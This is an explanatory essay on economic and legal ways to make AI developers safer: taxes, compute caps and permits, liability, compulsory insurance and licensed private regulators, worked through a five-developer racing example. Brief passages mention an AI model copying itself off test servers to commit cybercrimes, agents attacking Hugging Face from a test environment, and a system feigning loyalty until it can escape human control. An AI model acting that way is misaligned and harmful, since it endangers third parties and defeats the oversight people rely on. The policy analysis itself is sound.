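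Commitment devices can also be exploited. On blockchains, those who process transactions can see other people's orders before they take effect and profit by placing their own first. A mediator between AI developers could similarly misuse their plans, or take a bribe to misreport what one of them was doing. Sun and colleagues describe experiments in which one learning agent could learn to propose contracts that gave it almost all the benefit of cooperation. The five developers would together be 50 better off if they all paced than if they all raced, but a developer that expected a rival to take nearly all of this gain would have little reason to enter the talks.

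Krier does not think bargaining can deal with every danger. His agents rely on courts to enforce their contracts, and he accepts that they can do little about someone who intends to release a pathogen. He wants the state to prohibit actions that create catastrophic risks, because he thinks nobody can put a price on those risks.

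## Customer demand, taxes and tradable permits

Private bargains leave out most of the public's losses, but customers can still make developers more careful by paying more for safe products. How much they will pay depends on whether accidents hurt them or third parties, a distinction Trout (2025) draws in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* Customers reward a company for protecting them, at least when they can judge a product's safety. This incentive can weaken when safety requires a large upfront investment in research, because a company with many competitors has fewer sales over which to recover the cost.

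Third parties have no purchases to withhold. Customers could pay extra to protect them, but each customer would be tempted to let others pay. One of Trout's examples is an AI model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. Trout wrote this seven months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment.

### Safety in a supply chain

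*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the kind of safety that customers do reward. One provider supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it in a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each business then negotiates an access fee with the provider, decides how much safety training to add, and competes for customers.

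With simple values for the model's exponents, a business's cost per unit sold is *a* + *b*/(*k* + √*n*). Here *n* is the amount of safety data the provider uses, *k* is the amount the business adds, and *a* is the cost that training cannot remove. The provider's data counts for less because it is less relevant to the business's task. Each business adds data until *k* + √*n* reaches a target, and adds none if √*n* alone already reaches it.

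A business that reduces its accident costs can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. Sales taken from rivals benefit the business but not the industry, so businesses train more than would maximise their combined profit. With five businesses whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), the target is about 53% above that level, according to Tsoy's formulas. This does not mean the products are too safe for society, because industry profit leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers. But as the number of businesses grows, each sells less and has less reason to invest.

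The provider tends to do too little safety training. It bears no accident costs and gains from safety only by charging higher fees. Bargaining gives it only part of what its training is worth to the businesses. If it gets half of that value and charges a flat subscription, it uses about a quarter of the data that would maximise industry profit. The businesses would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each negotiates alone.

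Tsoy compares several ways for a regulator to increase safety.

| Measure | Effect on safety | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard for the businesses' products | Raises it if the standard is above the businesses' own target | Businesses may stop using AI |
| Minimum safety training by the provider | Raises it only if the provider must go beyond that target | The provider may leave the market |
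| Higher fines for accidents | Raises it | Lower profits may slow adoption |
| Subsidy for safety training | Raises it if paid to the businesses, or to the provider if the businesses do no training | Costs public money |

When a modest requirement makes the provider do more training, the businesses do less, so the final products are no safer. The requirement can still save money, because the provider's training serves every business.

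The model assumes perfect enforcement and excludes catastrophic risks. All its incentives come from losses to the business that uses the AI. Harm to third parties affects that business only if it has to pay for the harm, for example through damages afterwards or a tax beforehand.

### A price on harm

The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that the state could correct such failures with taxes. Faivre and Cen (2026) explain in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that the ideal rate is the marginal external cost, the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others. In the five-developer example, a racer causes a harm of 40 and bears 4 of it, so the correct charge is 36. Racing would then leave a developer 30 worse off than pacing, so all five would pace and nobody would pay the tax. Any charge above 6 would have the same effect, so the government would not need to know the exact harm.

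The rate matters more when developers differ. Suppose the five gain 10, 10, 20, 30 and 50 from racing, and each racer still causes a harm of 40. A developer races if its gain is more than the charge plus the 4 of harm it bears itself.

| Charge per racer | Developers that race | Total gains minus total harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All five | −80 |
| 7 | Those gaining 20, 30 and 50 | −20 |
| 20 | Those gaining 30 and 50 | 0 |
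| 36 | The one gaining 50 | 10 |
| 50 | None | 0 |

At the correct charge, the developer that gains 50 pays 36, bears a harm of 4 and keeps 10. Economists call this efficient because the gain exceeds the total harm of 40, so stopping the developer would leave society 10 worse off. The 36 would cover everyone else's expected loss, but efficiency requires only that the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Faivre and Cen point out that the revenue may go to unrelated spending unless the law reserves it for the people harmed.

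The argument is weaker if money cannot compensate for the harm. Suppose the expected harm of 40 is a 1% chance of losing 4,000, of which 3,600 would fall on others. If developers took a hundred separate risks like this, the charges would raise 3,600, enough to compensate others for the one disaster that would happen on average. This works for harms like factory fires, but not for a disaster that kills the people owed compensation, or one that happens early and prevents the remaining charges from being collected. In those cases, a developer's willingness to pay 36 is no evidence that any payment would persuade the victims to accept the risk, and a ban may be better than a tax.

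The correct charge can also depend on what other developers do. In the variant where a single racer causes all the harm, the first racer causes 180 in harm to others, and later racers add none. If four developers are already racing, the fifth owes nothing under a tax set exactly at marginal harm, so it races too, and all five racing remains an equilibrium. A flat charge of more than 10 on every racer would eliminate that equilibrium.

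### Tax or cap?

A government can cap the quantity of an activity instead of taxing it. If it knew every cost and benefit, it could reach the same result either way. If it misjudges what the activity is worth to companies, a tax still fixes the price, but companies do more or less of the activity than the government intended, whereas a cap fixes the quantity at a price that may be higher or lower than the government expected.

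The economist Martin Weitzman found that a tax is better than a cap if the damage from each additional unit of a harmful activity rises more slowly than the cost to companies of giving up each additional unit. If the damage rises faster, a cap is better. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) applies this rule to governments that affect one another.

For example, suppose a government regulates the computing power that developers use for training. It believes that 10 units would be best and that a tax of 20 per unit would produce this amount. In fact, each unit is worth 5 more to developers than the government thought, so the best amount is 11. In the first row of the table below, each additional unit does 4 more damage than the one before and is worth 1 less to developers. In the second row, each additional unit does 1 more damage and is worth 4 less.

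| Case | Units used under the cap | Units used under the tax | Loss from the cap | Loss from the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage rises steeply | 10 | 15 | 2.5 | 40 |
| Damage rises slowly | 10 | 11.25 | 2.5 | 0.16 |

A cap therefore suits a danger that rises sharply beyond a known point, like the safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model. It also suits developers that all value racing about equally, because a small error in the rate can then make a tax useless. In the original five-developer example, a tax of 5.9 stops none of the developers from racing, and a tax of 6.1 stops all five.

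The case for a cap is weaker if nobody knows where the threshold is. Suppose a disaster costing 10,000 will happen once computing power passes a threshold that is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 units. Each unit in that range adds one percentage point to the chance of disaster and therefore 100 to the expected damage. Because expected damage per unit is constant, Weitzman's rule favours a tax of 100 per unit. However, the rule compares average losses, so the objection about irreversible harm applies too.

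A government may not know enough about the damage to follow any such rule. Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The use of standards and prices for environment protection*, propose combining standards with prices because regulators can rarely work out the ideal tax. A government could set an acceptable amount of computing power and raise the tax until developers stayed within it. But finding the right rate by trial and error is dangerous if one mistake could be fatal.

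### Permits for computing power

Tradable permits combine a cap with a market. Suppose the five developers gain 10, 10, 20, 30 and 50 from racing, and the government issues a single permit to race. If a developer that gains 10 receives the permit, using it is worth 6 to that developer. The permit is worth 46 to the developer that gains 50, so that developer will outbid the others and buy it. The result is the same as with a tax of 36, whoever receives the permit first. Hsu explains in *Prices versus quantities* that taxes and permits both put a price on each unit of pollution and let polluters decide how much to cut, so those with the lowest costs cut the most.

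Trading works well for carbon dioxide because a tonne does the same damage whoever emits it. Computing power for training may be different, because the danger may depend on the most capable system. If five developers each receive permits for 20 units, one could buy the other 80 and train a single model with five times the computing power its own permits allowed. The total would stay within the cap, but the most capable system would be more advanced than without trading. A permit scheme designed for safety would therefore also need a limit on each training run that developers could not raise by buying permits.

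Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, do propose AI permits, but with different aims: to reduce emissions and help smaller companies compete. A governing body would give large AI companies free annual allowances for the power they use to run models for customers. Companies could sell spare allowances or save them for later years, and would face harsh penalties for exceeding their limits. Training would be exempt, because Bornstein and Bedi fear that a cap on all computing would harm research.

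Each company's allowance would be its computing output multiplied by a benchmark for power use and an adjustment factor. A company that used less power per operation than the benchmark would have allowances to sell. Bornstein and Bedi prove that a company facing a permit price uses less computing. For example, their formula gives a 29% fall in use when the permit price equals the ordinary cost of computing, but they take the permit price as given. Since a company that computes more also receives more allowances, the scheme resembles an efficiency standard more than a fixed cap. It would not slow the training of more capable models, and cheaper computing could help developers race.

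Free permits are usually allocated by "grandfathering", which bases each company's allowance on its past emissions. Applied to AI training, this would give the most permits to the developers that had done the most training. Developers that expected such a scheme would therefore have a reason to train more before it began.

### Paying for precautions

Governments can also subsidise safety. Trout cites a proposal by Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel to use tax policy to encourage safety by design, and another by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation to offer tax incentives for AI security. The case for subsidies is strongest for research that every developer can use, because markets undersupply it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research would also reduce the losses from pacing.

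But a developer can claim a credit for safety research and still race, so the credit doesn't reduce the gain of 6 from racing unless the developer must also pace to receive it. The government also has to decide what counts as safety. Tsoy's examples include training on human feedback, which can make a model more useful to customers as well as safer. A company might have done that work anyway, or might relabel other research to qualify. A credit against income tax is worth little to a company with no taxable profit, unless the government pays it in cash.

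Bornstein and Bedi also mention a scheme modeled on refundable bottle deposits. A developer would pay a deposit before releasing a model and get it back with interest if the model caused no safety problems within a set period. For rare disasters, the deposit would have to be very large. If racing has a 1% chance of causing one, the developer expects to lose 1% of its deposit, so the deposit must exceed 600 to outweigh a gain of 6. Matching the correct charge of 36 would take a deposit of 3,600, which is 600 times the gain. Few companies could set aside even 100 times what they gain from racing.

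### Taxing a stand-in for risk

Governments cannot directly measure how dangerous a developer's work is, so they would have to tax something related to it, such as computing power, electricity, sales or profit. Faivre and Cen warn that a poor substitute can leave harmful activity too cheap or burden useful activity. A tax on computing power, for instance, would also make safety tests more expensive.

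Companies can also reduce the taxed quantity without reducing the danger. Bornstein and Bedi argue that American restrictions on chip exports pushed the Chinese developer DeepSeek to find more efficient methods, which let it match leading models at a fraction of the cost. They see this as a success for efficiency, but it would be a problem for a government that taxes computing power as a measure of danger, because the same tax would apply to less and less of the risk.

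Most current American tax proposals have purposes other than slowing AI development. Faivre and Cen describe a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would start a public wealth fund with a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in shares. Such a tax could spread the profits from AI more widely, but a company would owe the same amount whether or not it slowed down. Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. This is closer to a charge on computing, but it also applies to data centres that have nothing to do with advanced AI.

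The taxes under discussion are also small compared with the money AI developers can raise. Bornstein and Bedi describe a proposal by Hebous and Vernon-Lin to charge data centres 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour to reduce pollution. At that rate, the tax on a training run that drew 100 megawatts for 100 days would be about $12.5 million. Anthropic raised more than 6,000 times that amount when it went public.

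### Why these markets need a state

Taxes and permits leave companies to decide how to respond, but only a state can make them binding. A permit has value only if somebody punishes companies that operate without one. If the five developers set up a permit market among themselves, any of them could stay out and race without paying for permits. Faivre and Cen point out that taxes have a practical advantage because governments already have the staff and legal powers to collect and audit them. In the United States, Congress can also pass a tax by a simple majority under a procedure called budget reconciliation, while many other bills need a supermajority to overcome a filibuster.

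A state's tax can still fail if companies move abroad. Suppose one of the five developers can relocate at a cost of 5. If it stays, races and pays the charge of 36, it ends up 30 worse off than if it had paced. If it moves and races, it ends up 1 better off and still harms others. Raising the charge would not help, because a developer that moves doesn't pay it. Bornstein and Bedi call this "AI leakage" and propose free permits to discourage it. A government could instead tax sales to domestic customers wherever the developer trained its model, but this would miss harm from models that a company tests or uses internally.

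Weitzman's work on several jurisdictions suggests that each government chooses its instrument according to its own costs and benefits from control. A country that expects to suffer only a small part of a worldwide disaster may therefore choose a lax policy, or none, even if all countries together would want a strict one.

Governments may also come to depend on the revenue. Faivre and Cen want an AI tax to help pay for oversight, as fees on tobacco companies help pay for their regulation in the United States. More funding is needed, since Congress provided no more than $10 million for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation for fiscal year 2026. But a tax that stops racing raises no revenue. In the original five-developer example, a charge of 36 brings in 0, while a charge of 5 brings in 25 because all five developers race and pay it, and the public still loses 100. A safety agency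 that relied on that 25 would lose money every time a developer decided to pace.

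## Liability and insurance

A government that taxes racing has to estimate the danger in advance. Courts can instead make a developer pay for harm after it happens. Under tort law, which deals with most harm outside contracts, victims can sue whoever injured them. Suppose again that racing in the five-developer example brings a 1% chance of causing 3,600 in harm to others. A developer that expects to pay for all of this harm would pay an average of 36 if it raced, far more than the 6 it would gain, so it paces. No official has to know that the chance is 1%, as long as the developer does.

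Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under fault-based liability, it pays only if it was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care. Under a test named after the American judge Learned Hand, a developer is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent. Pacing costs a developer 6 and saves others an expected 36, so racing fails the test. But according to Trout, courts mostly compare a company's behaviour with the best practice in its industry. If all five developers race, a court may find that racing is normal and hold none of them liable.

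Public pledges can raise the standard of reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that courts may treat voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, as evidence of reasonable practice. A company strengthens the case against itself if it publicly acknowledges a catastrophic risk and commits to such a standard. A pledge that nobody can enforce as a promise might therefore still help a victim in court, so company lawyers have a reason to keep pledges vague.

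Under strict liability, courts don't have to decide whether a developer took reasonable care, and developers pay even for harm that occurs despite every sensible precaution. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that strict liability makes people pay for insurance twice. Their health insurance often covers the same injuries as the company's liability insurance, which they also pay for through higher prices. Customers could therefore end up worse off even if strict liability made products safer. The objection is serious for ordinary injuries but weaker for disasters, where the gain in safety could be worth much more.

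### Developers that cannot pay

A developer cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer in the example has assets of 500. If its disaster costs others 3,600, it pays 500 and goes bankrupt, so its expected payment from racing is only 5. Racing still leaves it with an expected gain of 1, so it races. Liability would deter it only if it had assets of more than 600. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this situation in 1986 as the "judgment-proof problem".

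Fault-based liability can work better than strict liability when a disaster would cause more damage than the developer could pay for. Suppose a safety programme costs 4 and cuts the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%. Under strict liability, the programme saves a developer with assets of 500 only 2.5 in expected damages, so the developer doesn't run it. Under fault-based liability, the developer owes nothing if it runs the programme and expects to pay 5 if it doesn't, so it runs the programme. This works only if a court would find the developer negligent for not running the programme.

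Trout asked whether AI companies could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that insurers will cover for one company. In 2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have paid it, start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have needed more money from their investors. Trout concluded that the race for market share distorts the companies' decisions more than the prospect of bankruptcy does. Anthropic has since raised $81.3 billion by going public.

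That conclusion holds only for disasters of a certain size. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, estimates that the 2024 CrowdStrike computer outage cost the world tens of billions of dollars and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion. The money Anthropic raised might cover the losses from the outage, but only about 0.5% of the US losses from the pandemic.

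### Harms that never reach a court

Even a rich developer would face no liability for a disaster that left no court or no one to sue. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate the victims.

In smaller cases, victims may be unable to prove who harmed them. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who uses an AI tool to find a software flaw and write a program to exploit it. The victim may never learn that AI was involved. In the five-developer example, a developer that can pay the full 3,600 is still deterred if victims have more than a one-in-six chance of proving their case. A developer that has only 1,000 is deterred only if that chance is above 60%.

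Harm can also take decades to appear. Workers who breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s brought their largest lawsuits long afterwards, when some of the companies responsible no longer existed. The managers who make a risky decision may also have left by the time the harm appears.

A developer may also expect the government to pay. Trout calls this "charity hazard" and thinks AI companies could come to rely on such help as governments increasingly treat them as essential to the economy and national security. The help could be a bailout, emergency services, relief for victims, or generous contracts afterwards. A developer with assets of 3,600 would race if it expected the government to cover more than 3,000 of the damage. Trout found little such help after the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill of 2010, though he looked only briefly. He also notes that a disaster might lead to harsh regulation,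 in which case developers could not count on a rescue.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil, a law professor, wants courts to charge developers for uninsurable disasters before they happen. He proposes punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, for smaller incidents that could have been far worse. In his example in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, an AI system reveals in a minor incident that it does not share its makers' aims. The developer can then reprogram it or shut it down. A system that understood its situation better might have pretended to be loyal until it could escape human control. Ordinary damages would cover the minor loss but not the much larger risk the developer took.

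Suppose nobody could collect anything after the disaster in the five-developer example, but racing also brings a 10% chance of a near miss that costs its victims 5. Compensating them adds only 0.5 to the expected cost of racing. If the court also awards punitive damages of 360, liability adds 36.5. A developer with assets of 500 can pay the full 365, so the threat deters it even though it could not pay for the disaster.

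The scheme works only if near misses are fairly common. A developer with 500 to lose would race if the chance of a near miss were below 1.2%, whatever damages the court awarded. Weil concedes that punitive damages can deter only large incidents that come with smaller, more likely ones. Such damages would do little about an AI system that successfully hid its aims until the end.

Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen. If a court put it at 0.1% instead of 1%, it would award 36 instead of 360, and the developer would race. Developers might also learn to prevent near misses without making a disaster less likely. One answer, from the discussion of Weil's post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, is for courts to give heavy weight to how closely the risk of the near miss is linked to the risk of disaster, so that a developer pays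 most for incidents whose prevention would also have made a disaster less likely. American law greatly limits punitive damages, so it would have to change before courts could do any of this.

### Shared liability

If one developer cannot pay for all the damage it causes, the law could make its rivals pay the rest. American nuclear power has had such a system since 1975, when Congress amended the Price-Anderson Act, the law on compensation for nuclear accidents. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every operator in the country has to contribute. Trout cites a proposal by Benjamin Gil Friedman for similar "shared residual liability" among AI companies.

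Suppose each of the five developers has assets of 500 and all are liable for a disaster that any one of them causes. After a disaster, all five would lose their assets, and the victims would collect 2,500 of their 3,600 in losses instead of 500. However, a developer that races still expects to lose only 5, so it has no new reason to pace. Its rivals have more reason to stop it, since each of them now expects to lose another 5 when it races. Shared liability therefore works only if developers can watch and discipline one another.

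Trout doubts it would be enough. Nuclear operators pay into the shared layer only after an accident. They did not create a mutual insurer (one owned by its policyholders), pay premiums in advance or regulate themselves effectively until after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can replace a small chance of paying damages with a regular premium. Suppose the law requires every developer to insure against the full 3,600. If the premium matches the risk, a developer pays 36 if it races and nothing if it paces, so all five pace. The government has to make insurance compulsory because a developer with assets of 500 would not choose to pay 36 to avoid an expected loss of 5.

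A flat premium would make matters worse. If an insurer charges every developer 20 whatever it does, pacing doesn't lower the premium, and the insurer now pays for any disaster. For a developer with assets of 500, the gain from racing rises from 1 to 6. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else bears the loss. Insurers limit it by leaving part of the loss with the customer. If each developer pays the first 500 of any damages, the premium for racing needs to exceed the premium for pacing by only a little more than 1.

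Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), proposes strict liability for major AI disasters, with a cap on damages and compulsory insurance. Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer and not, for example, businesses using its model. This would reduce litigation and let insurers commit more money to covering developers. The cap need not favour the industry, because a company's assets already limit what it can pay. A cap set well above those assets, with insurance to match, would increase the amount of money at stake.

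Insurance cannot replace liability, because a company that nobody can sue has nothing to insure against. Comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), published by the Institute for Law & AI, criticise the draft for suggesting that insurance alone would make AI companies pay for the harm they cause.

### When insurers reduce harm

In a December 2025 paper, Trout concludes that insurance makes an industry safer despite moral hazard only if companies were previously taking too little care and the insurer has the means and the incentive to correct them. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance and would profit from greater demand for it. He says he completed the research before he joined and that AIUC did not fund it. While he was a consultant to the company, he and two of its founders, Dattani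 and Kvist, also argued for AI insurance in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*.

The pollution studies that Trout collects give his view some support. Insurance tended to reduce large accidents such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, but it had little benefit for small and frequent pollution and sometimes increased the harm. One likely reason is that insurers put more effort into large policies. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than others.

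Developers of advanced AI take too little care for several reasons besides the race for market share and free riding on safety research. One company's accident could ruin the whole industry's reputation, a harm the company wouldn't bear alone, and young companies with optimistic founders tend to neglect rare disasters. Insurers are outside the race, and regulators make them prepare for rare losses. European insurers, for example, must hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of surviving the next year.

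Trout does not expect insurers to correct these problems unless a government designs the market carefully. He contrasts two kinds of mandate.

| Feature | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy insurance | Many developers and businesses using AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| What it covers | Mostly small, frequent accidents | Specified catastrophes |
| Cover for each company | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
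| Self-insurance through a subsidiary | Allowed | Banned |
| What insurers would probably do | Sell cheap cover and wait for claims | Study the danger in advance |

The ban on self-insurance matters because companies such as Google and Microsoft already own "captives", subsidiaries that insure only their parent. A captive is not independent of the company it would supervise.

Few ordinary insurers would sell such large policies. Trout's contacts said they might cover a few hundred million dollars for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of that amount, and he expects the market to fail for coverage well above $500 million. He therefore wants AI companies to form a mutual. If they refuse, the government could force insurers to provide cover through a joint underwriting association. He prefers a mutual because its members would keep any surplus and have a reason to make sure the others are careful.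 He adds that the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 shields insurers from much of federal antitrust law, though not if they boycott a company. A mutual might therefore let rivals enforce safety standards that they could not agree on directly without antitrust risk.

A small mutual could restrain its members even if it did not know which were racing. Each racer in the example adds 36 to the mutual's expected claims. If the five developers share the cost equally, a racer pays 7.2 of this, more than the 6 it gains by racing. With seven members, it would pay only about 5.1 and would race, so a larger mutual would have to charge each member according to its conduct.

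The type of liability also affects whether a single dominant insurer favors higher safety standards. Under fault-based liability, better safety methods can raise the standard of care, and policyholders that are slow to adopt them could be sued. The insurer may therefore prefer to keep standards low. Strict liability removes this incentive because the insurer pays for every accident regardless of the standard.

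For the largest disasters, however, premiums are far too small to deter racing. Trout puts the limit of commercial insurance at $20 billion, about an eighth of 1% of what the pandemic cost the United States. If an insurer covered that share of the 3,600 in the example, it would pay out 4.5, and racing would raise the fair premium by less than 0.05. The insurer would therefore have to make developers safer by inspecting them and refusing to cover careless ones. Trout expects precautions against insurable disasters to reduce the risk of worse ones too. He has also proposed that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge for the rest of the risk, which would amount to a tax.

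### Nuclear power and cybersecurity

Trout's strongest example is nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers, a joint underwriting company, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants, and adjusts premiums according to what it finds. In the 1970s, insurers estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government report estimated once in 20,000. For a hundred reactors, the insurers' estimate meant an incident every four years, and the government's meant one every two hundred. Trout says the insurers' figure turned out to be roughly right, which suggests that insurers can price a rare danger with very little data.

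It is harder to show that insurers made nuclear plants safer. Serious incidents have since fallen by more than 90%, and Trout gives insurers much of the credit, but government regulators and the industry's own inspectors were also at work during that time. Three Mile Island's owners already had liability insurance when the accident happened. Insurers can also return to the same reactor for decades, whereas an AI developer replaces its models every few months.

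Schwarcz and Wolff think AI insurance will be more like cybersecurity insurance, where they say insurers did little to reduce risk. Companies did not have to report most attacks, so insurers lacked data, and attackers kept changing their methods. After an unexpected wave of ransomware attacks (which lock a victim's files until it pays) in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Insurers relied on questionnaires that missed important technical details, and brokers and customers resisted closer inspection. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue or industry instead of its security, so a company that improved its defences often paid no less. Such premiums are close to the flat premium in the five-developer example.

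Insurers can also save money by making harm harder to prove. Schwarcz and Wolff describe how lawyers supplied by cyber insurers sometimes kept investigators from recording which safeguards were in place, because a victim might use the record in court. As a result, insurers could not learn which safeguards worked. The same could happen with AI, where experts agree even less about which precautions are effective.

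Trout accepts much of this history but argues that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously and require measures such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits insurers' worries about cyber risk with helping to make that measure standard. Trout adds that insurers must be pricing the total risk fairly well because cyber insurance is profitable. Profits show that premiums exceed claims, but they don't show that there are fewer attacks.

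His argument about crude premiums is stronger. An insurer that cannot tell a careful company from a careless one can still charge more to companies that are larger or use AI more widely, which discourages excessive activity. In the example, this would help if racing made a developer visibly larger, but not if the developer raced by spending less on safety.

Both sides want companies to disclose more. Schwarcz and Wolff praise California's September 2025 law, which requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards. Its fines would do little to deter a disaster, since they are capped at $1 million even for an incident that causes more than $1 billion in damage. Trout also supports the law, because developers and their insurers have more reason to prevent accidents when they cannot hide them.

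### What insurers cover

Most existing business insurance policies contain little about AI. Trout's survey of them suggests that insurers would pay for many of the losses AI has caused so far, but not for catastrophes.

| Loss | Insurers' usual position |
|---|---|
| An AI agent gives wrong advice or writes faulty code | May pay under professional liability policies |
| AI in a physical product injures somebody or damages property | May pay under general liability policies |
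| An AI agent makes a data breach worse | Pay under a few cyber policies |
| War-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, or failure of critical infrastructure | Exclude it |

Courts tend to side with the customer when a policy is ambiguous, so insurers are now adding explicit exclusions. In late 2025, Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, was preparing new exclusions for generative AI. By January 2026, start-ups including AIUC, Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch were competing to sell cover for the excluded risks. Trout reported that OpenAI and Anthropic still could not buy enough insurance, because insurers were "balking" at the multibillion-dollar lawsuits the two companies already faced.

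AIUC and its competitors mostly insure against small and medium-sized accidents that hurt customers. Trout sees little reason to make this insurance compulsory, although his employer might gain if governments did.

### Liability and regulation

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. He wants strict liability, punitive damages, and insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. He was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until governments introduce proper regulation.

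In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that liability alone does little about the undersupply of safety research, which is a public good. Liability has also had political setbacks. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision.

Amodei calls for "regulation in addition to existing product liability rules, not either alone" in a passage of his second essay quoted by thezvi. Companies would pay for harm when they had failed to take reasonable care, and obeying a safety law would not protect them from lawsuits. His proposal is milder than Weil's because Anthropic would owe nothing for harm it could not reasonably have prevented. thezvi agrees that liability is essential but not sufficient.

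Liability and regulation can each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. Reporting rules give victims evidence and insurers data, while lawsuits can reach harms that regulators failed to foresee. Regulators can also act before anyone is hurt, when a developer still has money to lose. In the five-developer example, under liability alone, a developer with assets of 500 is only 1 better off by racing. A fine of 2 for racing, paid whether or not a disaster follows, would be enough to make it pace.

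## Private auditors and licensed regulators

To act before anyone is hurt, a government has to judge how dangerous an AI system is, but many of the people who can make that judgment are employed by AI companies. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments set the goals of regulation and let licensed private firms compete to achieve them. Clark works at Anthropic, which such a scheme would regulate.

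Legislatures struggle to turn a word like "safe" into technical requirements, so most governments have left the details to industry standards bodies. But under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, a business sets its own objectives and documents how it pursues them. The standard doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. Hadfield and Clark object that this leaves engineers employed by the industry to settle questions that voters and their representatives should decide.

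### A market for regulation

A regulatory market would work in four steps:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve that outcome.
3. It requires every developer to buy regulation from one of them. The regulator can then inspect the developer, impose requirements and collect fines.
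4. It keeps checking the results, and suspends or revokes the licence of a regulator that misses the target.

Developers could switch regulators, so regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. In theory they would not compete by being lenient, because each would have to meet the government's target to keep its licence.

Competition among private regulators should bring money and expertise into regulation. Engineers could leave an AI company to start a regulator, and investors could fund several methods at once. Hadfield and Clark expect these regulators to build tools that keep pace with AI, such as software that searches self-driving cars' data for dangerous behaviour. A government might oversee five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. One regulator could hold licences in several countries, so a company could sell in all of them without the countries agreeing on common rules.

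These advantages shrink when only a few companies develop the most advanced AI. Overseeing three regulators is not much easier than overseeing five developers. Hadfield and Clark accept that two or three developers could hardly support a competitive market for regulators, because each regulator needs several clients and must be at risk of losing them.

The results of regulation are also hard to check when disasters are rare. A government can count car accidents, and it can test whether a chatbot meets a Chinese standard that requires refusing at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. But if each racer in the five-developer example has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, there is a 95% chance of no disaster even if all five race. A regulator that ignored racing would therefore usually look as successful as one that prevented it.

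For such dangers, Hadfield and Clark would replace the count with expert judgement. In their example, a government wants to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons. It sets a deadline for developers to hire a licensed firm for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. A panel of experts licenses only firms whose tests give "high confidence" that a model would not help people make these weapons, and keeps reviewing those firms' work. The government therefore still needs its own experts, though fewer than if it tested every model itself.

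### Choosing and paying the judge

A developer that chooses its regulator has a reason to choose a lax one. Suppose private regulators in the five-developer example impose a fine of 15 on any developer they catch racing. A strict regulator catches 60% of racers, so a client that races pays an average fine of 9. That is more than the 6 it would gain by racing, so it paces instead. A lax regulator catches only 10%, so the average fine is 1.5 and a client is 4.5 better off racing than pacing. A developer would therefore pay up to 4.5 more for the lax regulator.

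The threat of losing a licence has to outweigh this temptation. If the lax regulator charges each of the five developers an extra 4, it earns 20 more than a strict one. If the government has a one-in-four chance of noticing the laxity, the licence must be worth more than 80 to the regulator.

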